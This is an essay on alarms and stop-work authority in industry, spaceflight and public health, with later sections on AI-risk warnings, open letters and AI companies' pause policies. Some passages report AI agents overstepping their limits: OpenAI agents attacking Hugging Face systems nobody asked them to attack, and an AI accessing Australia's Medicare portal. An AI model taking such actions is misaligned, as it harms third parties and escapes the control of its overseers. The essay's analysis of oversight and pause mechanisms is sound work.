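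The right to stop work was little use to people who had convinced themselves there was no danger. A rule set in advance might have been more useful, such as one that work stops whenever the pressure in a sealed well doesn't stay at zero. Nobody would have had to decide whether the explanation for the pressure was good enough before stopping.

Stopping a job can also make the worker unpopular. David Weber and colleagues interviewed workers about stop-work authority for a 2018 paper titled *'We can stop work, but then nothing gets done.'* A Toyota worker who pulls the cord gets help with a problem, but a rig worker who stops the job may leave dozens of colleagues idle at great expense, with everyone knowing who is responsible.

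### Engineers who don't answer for the schedule

During Columbia's last flight in 2003, engineers worried about the foam that had hit its wing and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers didn't pursue the request. As before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that something was wrong.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle programme. The authority would control the technical requirements, so a manager would need its agreement to fly without meeting one. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The people who wanted to launch would again have to prove that it was safe.

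NASA set up the authority over the next two years and reorganised it in 2006, spreading the role among its research centres. An engineer who disagrees with a project manager can now take the dispute up a separate chain of command, as far as the head of the agency if necessary.

The arrangement was tested publicly in June 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared the shuttle "no-go" because foam might still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely.

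The new authority was more than a formality, even though the launch went ahead. In 1986 the people at the top hadn't known that anyone objected, whereas Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why, and the objectors had considered what would happen to the crew if they were right. In February 2009, after a valve had broken on an earlier flight, a long review ended without approval for the next launch, and NASA waited until March while engineers did more work.

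The safety record can't settle how much the authority helped. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. If the risk had stayed at its earlier average of 2 losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

NASA also changed the tank and began inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so even with a longer record it would be hard to attribute any improvement in safety to the new authority.

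### An alarm that nobody has to answer

The Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern after hearing from a committee of experts. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty among nearly all countries, the event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and be one that may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General can then recommend measures, but these are not binding.

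WHO's Emergency Committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, when WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf chaired, reviewed these events in 2021. It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, about a week before it did. The panel was harsher about what followed, calling February 2020 a "lost month" because most governments waited to see what would happen. Many acted only once their hospitals began to fill. WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March got far more attention than the emergency declaration, although the regulations at that time gave the word no legal meaning.

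An earlier declaration would therefore have helped only if governments had responded to it. A week matters when cases double every few days, but governments let more than four weeks pass after the alarm sounded. In the other schemes, somebody has a duty to respond. The Toyota team leader has to walk over, and the hospital team has to come to the bedside.

Governments had some reason to wait. Each could see that few others seemed alarmed. The declaration also lacked exact instructions for what health ministers should do immediately, much as the bell in the Newcastle station lacked instructions for the people who heard it.

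Countries amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. They also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. The recommendations are still not binding.

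A binding alarm might not work better. Few governments would let an outside body close their borders or schools. If they did, the committee would know that each declaration could cost billions, and would probably wait for stronger evidence. In January 2020, committee members asked for a level of alarm below a full emergency. A lower level might have helped more than one above a full emergency, because the committee could have used it while the evidence was still uncertain.

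A better compromise would be for each government to pass a rule that a WHO declaration automatically releases money, starts testing at airports and brings ministers together within 48 hours. This would spare any minister from having to be the first to look worried, without giving WHO power over anyone.

### When the rule does harm

Delegating authority leads to needless stops. These are worth tolerating when they cause little disruption, as with a cord that usually doesn't stop anything when pulled. They matter more when the response itself can hurt people. In the radar study's original analysis, 11% of aircraft were climbing or descending too fast twelve seconds after a TCAS instruction, which can bring them close to a third aircraft.

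People can also follow a rule when it doesn't fit. The usual remedy is an exception, but a broad exception brings back the hesitation that the rule was meant to remove. Pilots may ignore TCAS if obeying it would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground. That exception is narrow, and the crew can check whether it applies. An exception for crews who can see the other aircraft would be much broader, because a crew that would rather not climb can nearly always persuade itself that it has the right plane in view.

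The risk grows if the device acts by itself. Boeing gave its 737 MAX software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, issues instructions but normally leaves the pilots to carry them out. Pilots take a few seconds to respond and sometimes disobey, but they can also refuse an instruction that makes no sense.

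Rights that staff are afraid to use also do harm. A hospital that has told every nurse she may call the emergency team can believe it has solved the problem, and after a death it can blame the nurse who didn't call. She is then worse off than before she had the right, because she is responsible for calling but still has to face the consultant if she does.

### What makes the authority real?

The working schemes differ most clearly from the nominal ones in what happens to whoever acts. A Toyota worker gets help within a minute, and a relative who uses Martha's Rule gets a clinician from another team. But the rig worker gets an argument about lost time, and a country that reports an outbreak may face travel bans.

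It also helps if the first step is small. Pulling the cord calls a team leader and invoking Martha's Rule triggers a review, and in both cases somebody else decides whether to do anything drastic. Stop-work authority often starts with the drastic step. A rig operator could let workers call a ten-minute pause, which any of them might do several times a week, and keep the full stop for cases where the pause reveals a problem.

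Nurses need to be able to call the emergency team when they are worried about a patient, even if no observable trigger has been met. A trigger such as a pulse of 140 lets a nurse call without having to argue her case, but a patient can be dying with a pulse of 130. A right to call on worry alone covers that patient only if the team comes without asking the nurse to justify herself.

The person who can overrule an alarm shouldn't be the person it inconveniences. NASA's technical authority meets this condition fairly well because its engineers aren't responsible for the schedule, although the head of the agency is responsible for both the engineering and the schedule. Martha's Rule meets it when the reviewing clinician is independent of the ward, which may be difficult to arrange in a small hospital at night.

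Practice matters most for rare alarms. Toyota workers get daily practice as part of their normal work, but pilots need a simulator. EUROCONTROL recommends regular sessions with realistic scenarios that pilots don't know about in advance.

Finally, an organisation has to count the alarms that people should have raised but didn't. If a ward makes five calls a month, it may have few patients in danger, or its staff may be afraid to call. The MERIT researchers could tell the difference because they checked how many patients had met the criteria for a call, and EUROCONTROL could make a similar check because radar showed what each aircraft did after the instruction. A hospital can do the same without research funding by reviewing the last 50 unexpected admissions to intensive care and finding out when each patient first met the criteria and when somebody called.

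## Have warnings about AI spread the way other warnings do?

AI has no alarm as clear as Toyota's cord or the device that signals pilots to climb. People who fear that AI could escape human control have relied on essays, open letters, resignations and a few alarming incidents. Yudkowsky and Grace argued about fire alarms because they disagreed about what such warnings would achieve. Enough has happened since then to check their predictions.

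### What did Yudkowsky and Grace expect?

In 2017, Yudkowsky predicted that the signs of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can, would stay open to dispute until very near the end. He expected no event after which everyone knew that everyone else accepted the danger, so anyone who acted would still risk looking foolish.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew in 1903. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, but work at the frontier always feels hard. And people can explain away almost any achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, he thinks people mostly learned that chess was easier than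 it had seemed.

In 2021, Grace doubted that people needed a clear alarm about AI, though she didn't predict whether there would be one. She expected concern to grow as evidence accumulated, people discussed it, and a few brave people spoke up early despite the embarrassment. She thought the world had come to worry about the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and climate change without any single alarm. She also suggested that a famous scientist's warning about AI would be more like a fire alarm than a technical breakthrough would, because the scientist takes responsibility for judging the danger.

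Yudkowsky wanted people to act straight away, because those who say "later" this year will probably say it again next year. He said anyone who really meant to work on the problem later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and publish it. Grace, by contrast, thought that someone whose best guess was that nothing needed doing shouldn't act just because no alarm was coming. They should read the signals around them and correct for a bias towards calm.

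### What has happened since?

The first big public warnings came in 2023. In March, thousands of people called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no pause followed. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

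The May statement already contradicted one detail of Yudkowsky's forecast. He had expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep writing articles about the folly of such fears until AGI was almost complete. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, kept dismissing the fears, but the heads of three rival companies had signed it.

| Date | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 30,000 people | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
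| May 2023 | At first, over 350 researchers, engineers and executives | That governments and others treat extinction from AI as a global priority |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of AI companies | Freedom to criticise their employers over risk |
| October 2025 | More than 50,000 people | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies | Tools for slowing AI development |

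The count for October 2025 comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In both of their letters, employees asked for less than the public had in the big petitions. Perhaps employees are less worried, but they also have more to lose by signing a radical demand, and a mild one can attract their bosses' support.

Several AI company bosses signed the most recent letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow that process. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who had signed by 28 July. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about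 AI, later gave the total as 1,324.

About six weeks after the letter, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

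Other AI leaders soon responded. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed work.

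These endorsements involved little commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they had developed, according to the same outlet's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026).

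Others refused. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that his own company had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", the commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

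On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

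### Who was right?

Grace's account fits this sequence better. Concern grew through evidence, argument and people speaking up, and nobody had to wait for one decisive event. The sequence also supports her guess about famous people, since chief executives who would not have signed the pause letter in 2023 publicly agreed with a rival within days of his essay.

It is harder to say how much each warning contributed. The attack by OpenAI's agents and the employees' letter both came in July, and Amodei cites the attack, but not the letter, as a reason for changing his mind. He might well have written the essay even if nobody had signed a letter.

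Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain open to dispute. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". Alberto mentions another reading, that the same incidents came from ordinary negligence across the industry. Amodei admits that the July attack would be easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage.

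Voicing concern also became safe for some people but not for others. An employee who signs the same statement as the chief executive has little reason to fear looking foolish at work, but a minister may still have plenty of reason to fear it if their government wants to win the AI race.

Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to refute because he allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end. If AGI arrives in 2028, the concern people voiced in 2026 will have come late, much as he expected. If it arrives in 2050, the people who signed the same letters will have worried decades ahead on arguable evidence, which is closer to what Grace expected.

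### How many judgements are in a thousand signatures?

A list of 1,134 people who work on AI would be very strong evidence of danger if each of them had examined the risk separately. But people who have read the same reports and talked to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose n people each estimate a risk, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

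n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is only 0.1, the 1,134 signatures are worth about 9.9 independent judgements. Adding the next 190 people barely changes this, because no number of signatures can be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten.

Nobody has measured the true correlation, but there are reasons to think it isn't small. The signers work for a handful of companies and see many of the same results. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some employees may also have signed because their managers had. The Talmudic judges avoided this problem by having junior members vote first.

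Shared information can also be useful. Employees may agree because they have all seen unpublished results that outsiders haven't. On Yudkowsky's own argument, the people at the leading projects are best placed to know what is coming. Ten independent judgements from them could easily be worth more than a hundred from people who only read the news.

A signature is also weak evidence of how worried someone is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both want the government to develop these tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes them as a way to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The March 2023 letter called for a pause, but many of the signers researchers interviewed said they had neither expected nor advocated one.

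The list also doesn't show how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign. Someone whose name is missing may disagree with the statement, be afraid to sign it, or never have seen it.

Readers looking for independent reasons will find the comments more useful than the number of signers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list on the first day, counted 70 people who had added a comment, about 6% of the signers. Some of the comments contain specific evidence. In one on the letter's website, Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, describes tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

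### What is a letter good for, then?

A letter can still create common knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A letter can do this even if the signatories didn't reach their views independently. A worried engineer needs to know that colleagues won't laugh at him, and he can learn that from a public list of names.

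Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had used a letter in this way earlier in 2026, when they asked for limits on military uses of AI. They wrote that the US government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They argued that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* (2026)).

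Anonymous signatures do this less well, because nobody knows whom to approach. Akrolsmir counted 267 anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, about 24%, which is a lot for a statement that several company leaders had openly signed. Some may value their privacy, but others may have doubted that their bosses' approval would last.

The employees who signed in 2024 had more obvious reasons for caution. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. The Hill reports that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google the year before so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. These few cases show that legal and professional pressure keeps some people quiet, but nobody seems to have surveyed AI employees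 to find out how many.

Public praise for caution can also mislead. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rival companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He thinks the effects are usually good, and he is probably right, since a sensible safety practice is useful even when a company adopts it for a mistaken reason.

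### What have surveys and experiments measured?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited. That figure rose to 52% by August 2023 but then changed little, at 51% a year later and 50% in 2025.

This looks more like one jump than the steady growth Grace described. ChatGPT had become popular in the meantime, and both 2023 letters had appeared, so the surveys can't show which mattered. Pew's question is also broad. Someone might be more concerned than excited about AI because of jobs or fake videos and never think about extinction.

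Researchers' views have shifted but remain unsettled. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the previous year. But when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. A similar gap had appeared in an earlier survey, and Yudkowsky cited it as evidence that people were giving numbers they had no way to estimate.

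Detecting pluralistic ignorance about AI requires asking people both what they think and what they believe others think. Julian Michael and colleagues did this in 2022 with 480 people who work on language technology. Only 17% agreed that making systems bigger could solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would. So researchers can badly misjudge each other, in this case by overestimating how impressed their colleagues were by AI's progress. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

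Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of people's fears about AI since the letters of 2026. Until someone does, we can't say whether the public or the staff of AI companies are privately more worried than they appear.

A few experiments have tested whether warnings change people's minds. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, a rise in concern just after reading a headline may not last.

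It is also unclear whether telling people that experts agree would have much effect. The best evidence comes from climate change. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues ran an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries to test the message that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of the scientific consensus by nearly half a standard deviation, but it increased worry by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation and didn't directly raise support for public action.

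A similar message about AI might have even less effect, because experts agree less about it. But warnings about AI may have more effect because they are newer, whereas people have heard about climate change for decades. No published experiment seems to have shown people the letters or incidents of 2026 and measured what they would then support.

### If so many people are worried, why does the work continue?

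The heads of AI companies have said publicly that the danger is serious, and they are still building the technology. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that in early November Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. Fear of looking foolish might explain silence, but it can't easily explain why these leaders speak out and keep building. At least four other explanations are possible.

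#### They disagree about the facts

People might disagree about how large the danger is or what a delay would achieve. In Grace's 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Many others gave very low probabilities.

Such differences matter more for AI than for smoke, because slowing down could cost far more than leaving a building. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths once it was good enough, each year of delay would cost 30 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more of them than it cost only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than

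30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

A researcher can oppose a slowdown without being embarrassed, greedy or careless. One who puts the risk at 5%, and thinks an extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, expects a reduction of 0.5 percentage points and should support the delay. One who puts the risk at 2% and agrees about everything else expects a reduction of only 0.2 points and should oppose it. Anyone who also cares about future generations, or doubts the cures will arrive that quickly, should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

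#### They have money at stake

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to gain time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

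If money were the main influence, we would expect companies to support cheap measures and resist laws that bind them. There is some evidence of this. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The six-week delay is evidence against money being the main influence, though the company continued smaller research projects in the meantime.

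#### They are afraid of falling behind

*Pacing the Frontier* gives this explanation, saying that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman and Brockman similarly complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. But the companies might instead be like the two night-shift workers who each wanted to leave if the other would. Public statements can help people in the workers' position, who only need to know each other's intentions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would still gain by breaking its word, so somebody has to check that companies keep their word and punish those that don't.

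Events after Amodei's essay are consistent with a mixture of the two. OpenAI quickly matched the promise to admit evaluators, which requires little sacrifice and is easy to check, but no agreement to slow down followed. However, Amodei writes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, so the companies might have failed to agree even if they all wanted to.

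Governments face the same problem and trust each other less. Trump's reply and the Global Times article both treat slowing down as a benefit to the other side.

#### They don't believe the people giving the warning

People have accused Amodei of hype, "doomerism" and seeking regulations that favour his company. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026) replies that he signed the statement simply because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said.

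He may be right about his friends, but readers who don't know them need another way to judge. They can ask how likely the same warning would be if there were no serious danger. Suppose a company would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 40% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention and investors. Its warning would then only double the odds that the danger is serious. Now suppose an employee would give up a good job over AI risk 10% of the time if the danger were serious and 1% of the time if it were not. If readers chose one employee in advance and that person quit over AI risk, the odds would rise tenfold.

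But we don't choose in advance which employees we hear about. In a company of several thousand people, somebody will probably leave in alarm whether or not the danger is real. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left in September, saying that AI companies put competition ahead of safety, but his resignation was weaker evidence than we would infer from the tenfold figure. It would be stronger evidence if many people left, or if the few who did had seen something others could check.

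Distrust also affects what people will support. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, fear that rules like those Amodei proposes would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright. These critics oppose Amodei's plan, but they take the danger at least as seriously as he does.

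Of the four explanations, fear of falling behind best fits the companies' behaviour, because it predicts that they will warn people and keep building at the same time. Money probably strengthens that fear, since investors punish a company that loses its lead. Disagreement about the facts is more likely to matter among governments and the public, who haven't seen what the companies have seen and have good reason to distrust them.

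### Was it right to wait?

Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in 2017 by saying that people who can't think of anything useful to do should spend a couple of hours trying. He thought people who keep putting the work off are usually avoiding it. Amodei's case is stronger than the ones Yudkowsky was answering, because he gives a reason for waiting that could stop applying, and he says it has. Anthropic also worked on safety in the meantime. But it is much easier to explain afterwards why the time to act has come than to say beforehand what evidence would show it.

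Agreeing in advance to act on a warning sign isn't enough if nobody defines the sign. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how AI companies could stop work together, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts said that companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Like "I'll leave if it gets serious", that phrase doesn't define the threshold, so two experts who both agreed could look at the July attack and disagree about whether it met the threshold.

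Yudkowsky suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed that a certain response was right. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date isn't what is stopping them.

The test can reveal a fear of looking foolish, but it can't distinguish it from a fear of competition. In the imagined world everyone else is responding too, so a company that slows down doesn't fall behind its rivals. An executive who would happily slow down in that world may not be held back by embarrassment at all. To tell the two fears apart, he could ask whether he would slow down if his rivals had secretly agreed to do the same, but the public still thought anyone worried about AI was a fool.

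Grace's advice to read the signals has held up fairly well for someone deciding what to believe. A person who followed it would have become more worried in 2023 and again in 2026, without having to accept Yudkowsky's view in 2017. The advice is less useful for deciding when to start preparing, because evaluators need training, laws take years, and governments can't quickly build ways to check what a rival country is doing. In July 2026, more than a thousand people who build AI were still calling for work to start on the tools to slow it down.

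## Who can stop AI work when a warning comes?

In most cases, only the company training an AI model can order the training to stop, and it follows rules it wrote for itself. A public letter can show AI executives that their rivals are worried too, but it can't stop a training run.

The main rules for stopping AI work are frontier safety policies. Under these policies, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises to add safeguards or stop if a model crosses a threshold. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in the policies it compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

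Such a threshold is meant to work as a pre-set trigger, like the pulse of 140 that lets a nurse call an emergency team. Applying it takes more judgment than reading a pulse off a monitor, because an AI company has to decide whether its model could help somebody build a weapon.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could:

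- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
- do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress.

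Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold in that year.

The research threshold has been hard to define. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross it if AI tools are speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a sudden acceleration. That is a fair argument, but outsiders have less reason to trust a threshold if the company keeps adjusting it as its models get closer to it.

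Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises certain safeguards, such as filters that block help with weapons, and publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally adds significantly to the risk of sabotage or runaway research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

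At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who is in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust have to approve the risk report only if Anthropic's case rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create.

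Outsiders must review the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly, but Anthropic doesn't yet have to wait for them, and they can't block anything.

Anthropic promises to delay its work in only two situations. In one, it has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, Anthropic has no duty to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

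### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It removed that promise when it rewrote its policy. Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models.

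An example shows when this is right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a careless rival will be first to build a very dangerous system, and a 4% chance of catastrophe if it is. If the careful company gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The total risk is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%.

Now suppose the careful company pauses. This halves the risk from its own system to 1% but doubles the chance that the rival wins, to 60%. The total becomes

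0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.8%.

The pause has made things slightly worse. But if it had raised the rival's chance to only 50%, the total would have fallen to 2.5%. The break-even point is about 53%, and nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. A company that would lose billions by pausing has a reason to guess high.

Anthropic also found it too rigid to list the exact safeguards future models would need. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, which leaves room for better methods but also for disagreement about what counts as strong.

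Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine he was worried that losing the old tripwires could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. NASA's engineers similarly came to accept O-ring damage over successive flights.

The change may also affect other companies. In Granovetter's example of a crowd, nobody follows the first rioter if the person who would join after seeing just one other person riot is gone. Under its old promise, Anthropic would stop without waiting for anyone. Its commitment to match its competitors now applies only if all of them are already careful. If every company adopted the same condition, they could all wait for each other indefinitely. Anthropic partly avoids this by promising to try to match any single competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but it doesn't promise to delay its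 work until it has.

Still, a company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model in November. Critics of the rewrite would reply that nobody can require the company to do so again.

### What would make OpenAI stop?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It defines two levels for each, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

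OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The Critical level is therefore a trigger for stopping work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that point to work out further safeguards.

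At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, even though they would lose most from a delay. A board committee oversees those leaders. It can delay a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, so some directors can overrule the executives.

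OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the structure but concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

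According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils, which review and approve a plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. All three companies therefore measure their own models and interpret the results themselves.

### How quickly did OpenAI act in 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 tested these arrangements, most of them at OpenAI.

| Warning signal | When OpenAI knew | What it did |
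|---|---|---|
| 18 June: its AI accessed Australia's Medicare portal | August | Told the Australian government on 10 September |
| 11–13 July: its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 20 July | Restricted agents' access, then announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some training |
| Early August: tests of a new model, Astra, suggested it might be Critical in cybersecurity | 6 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, as announced on 7 August |
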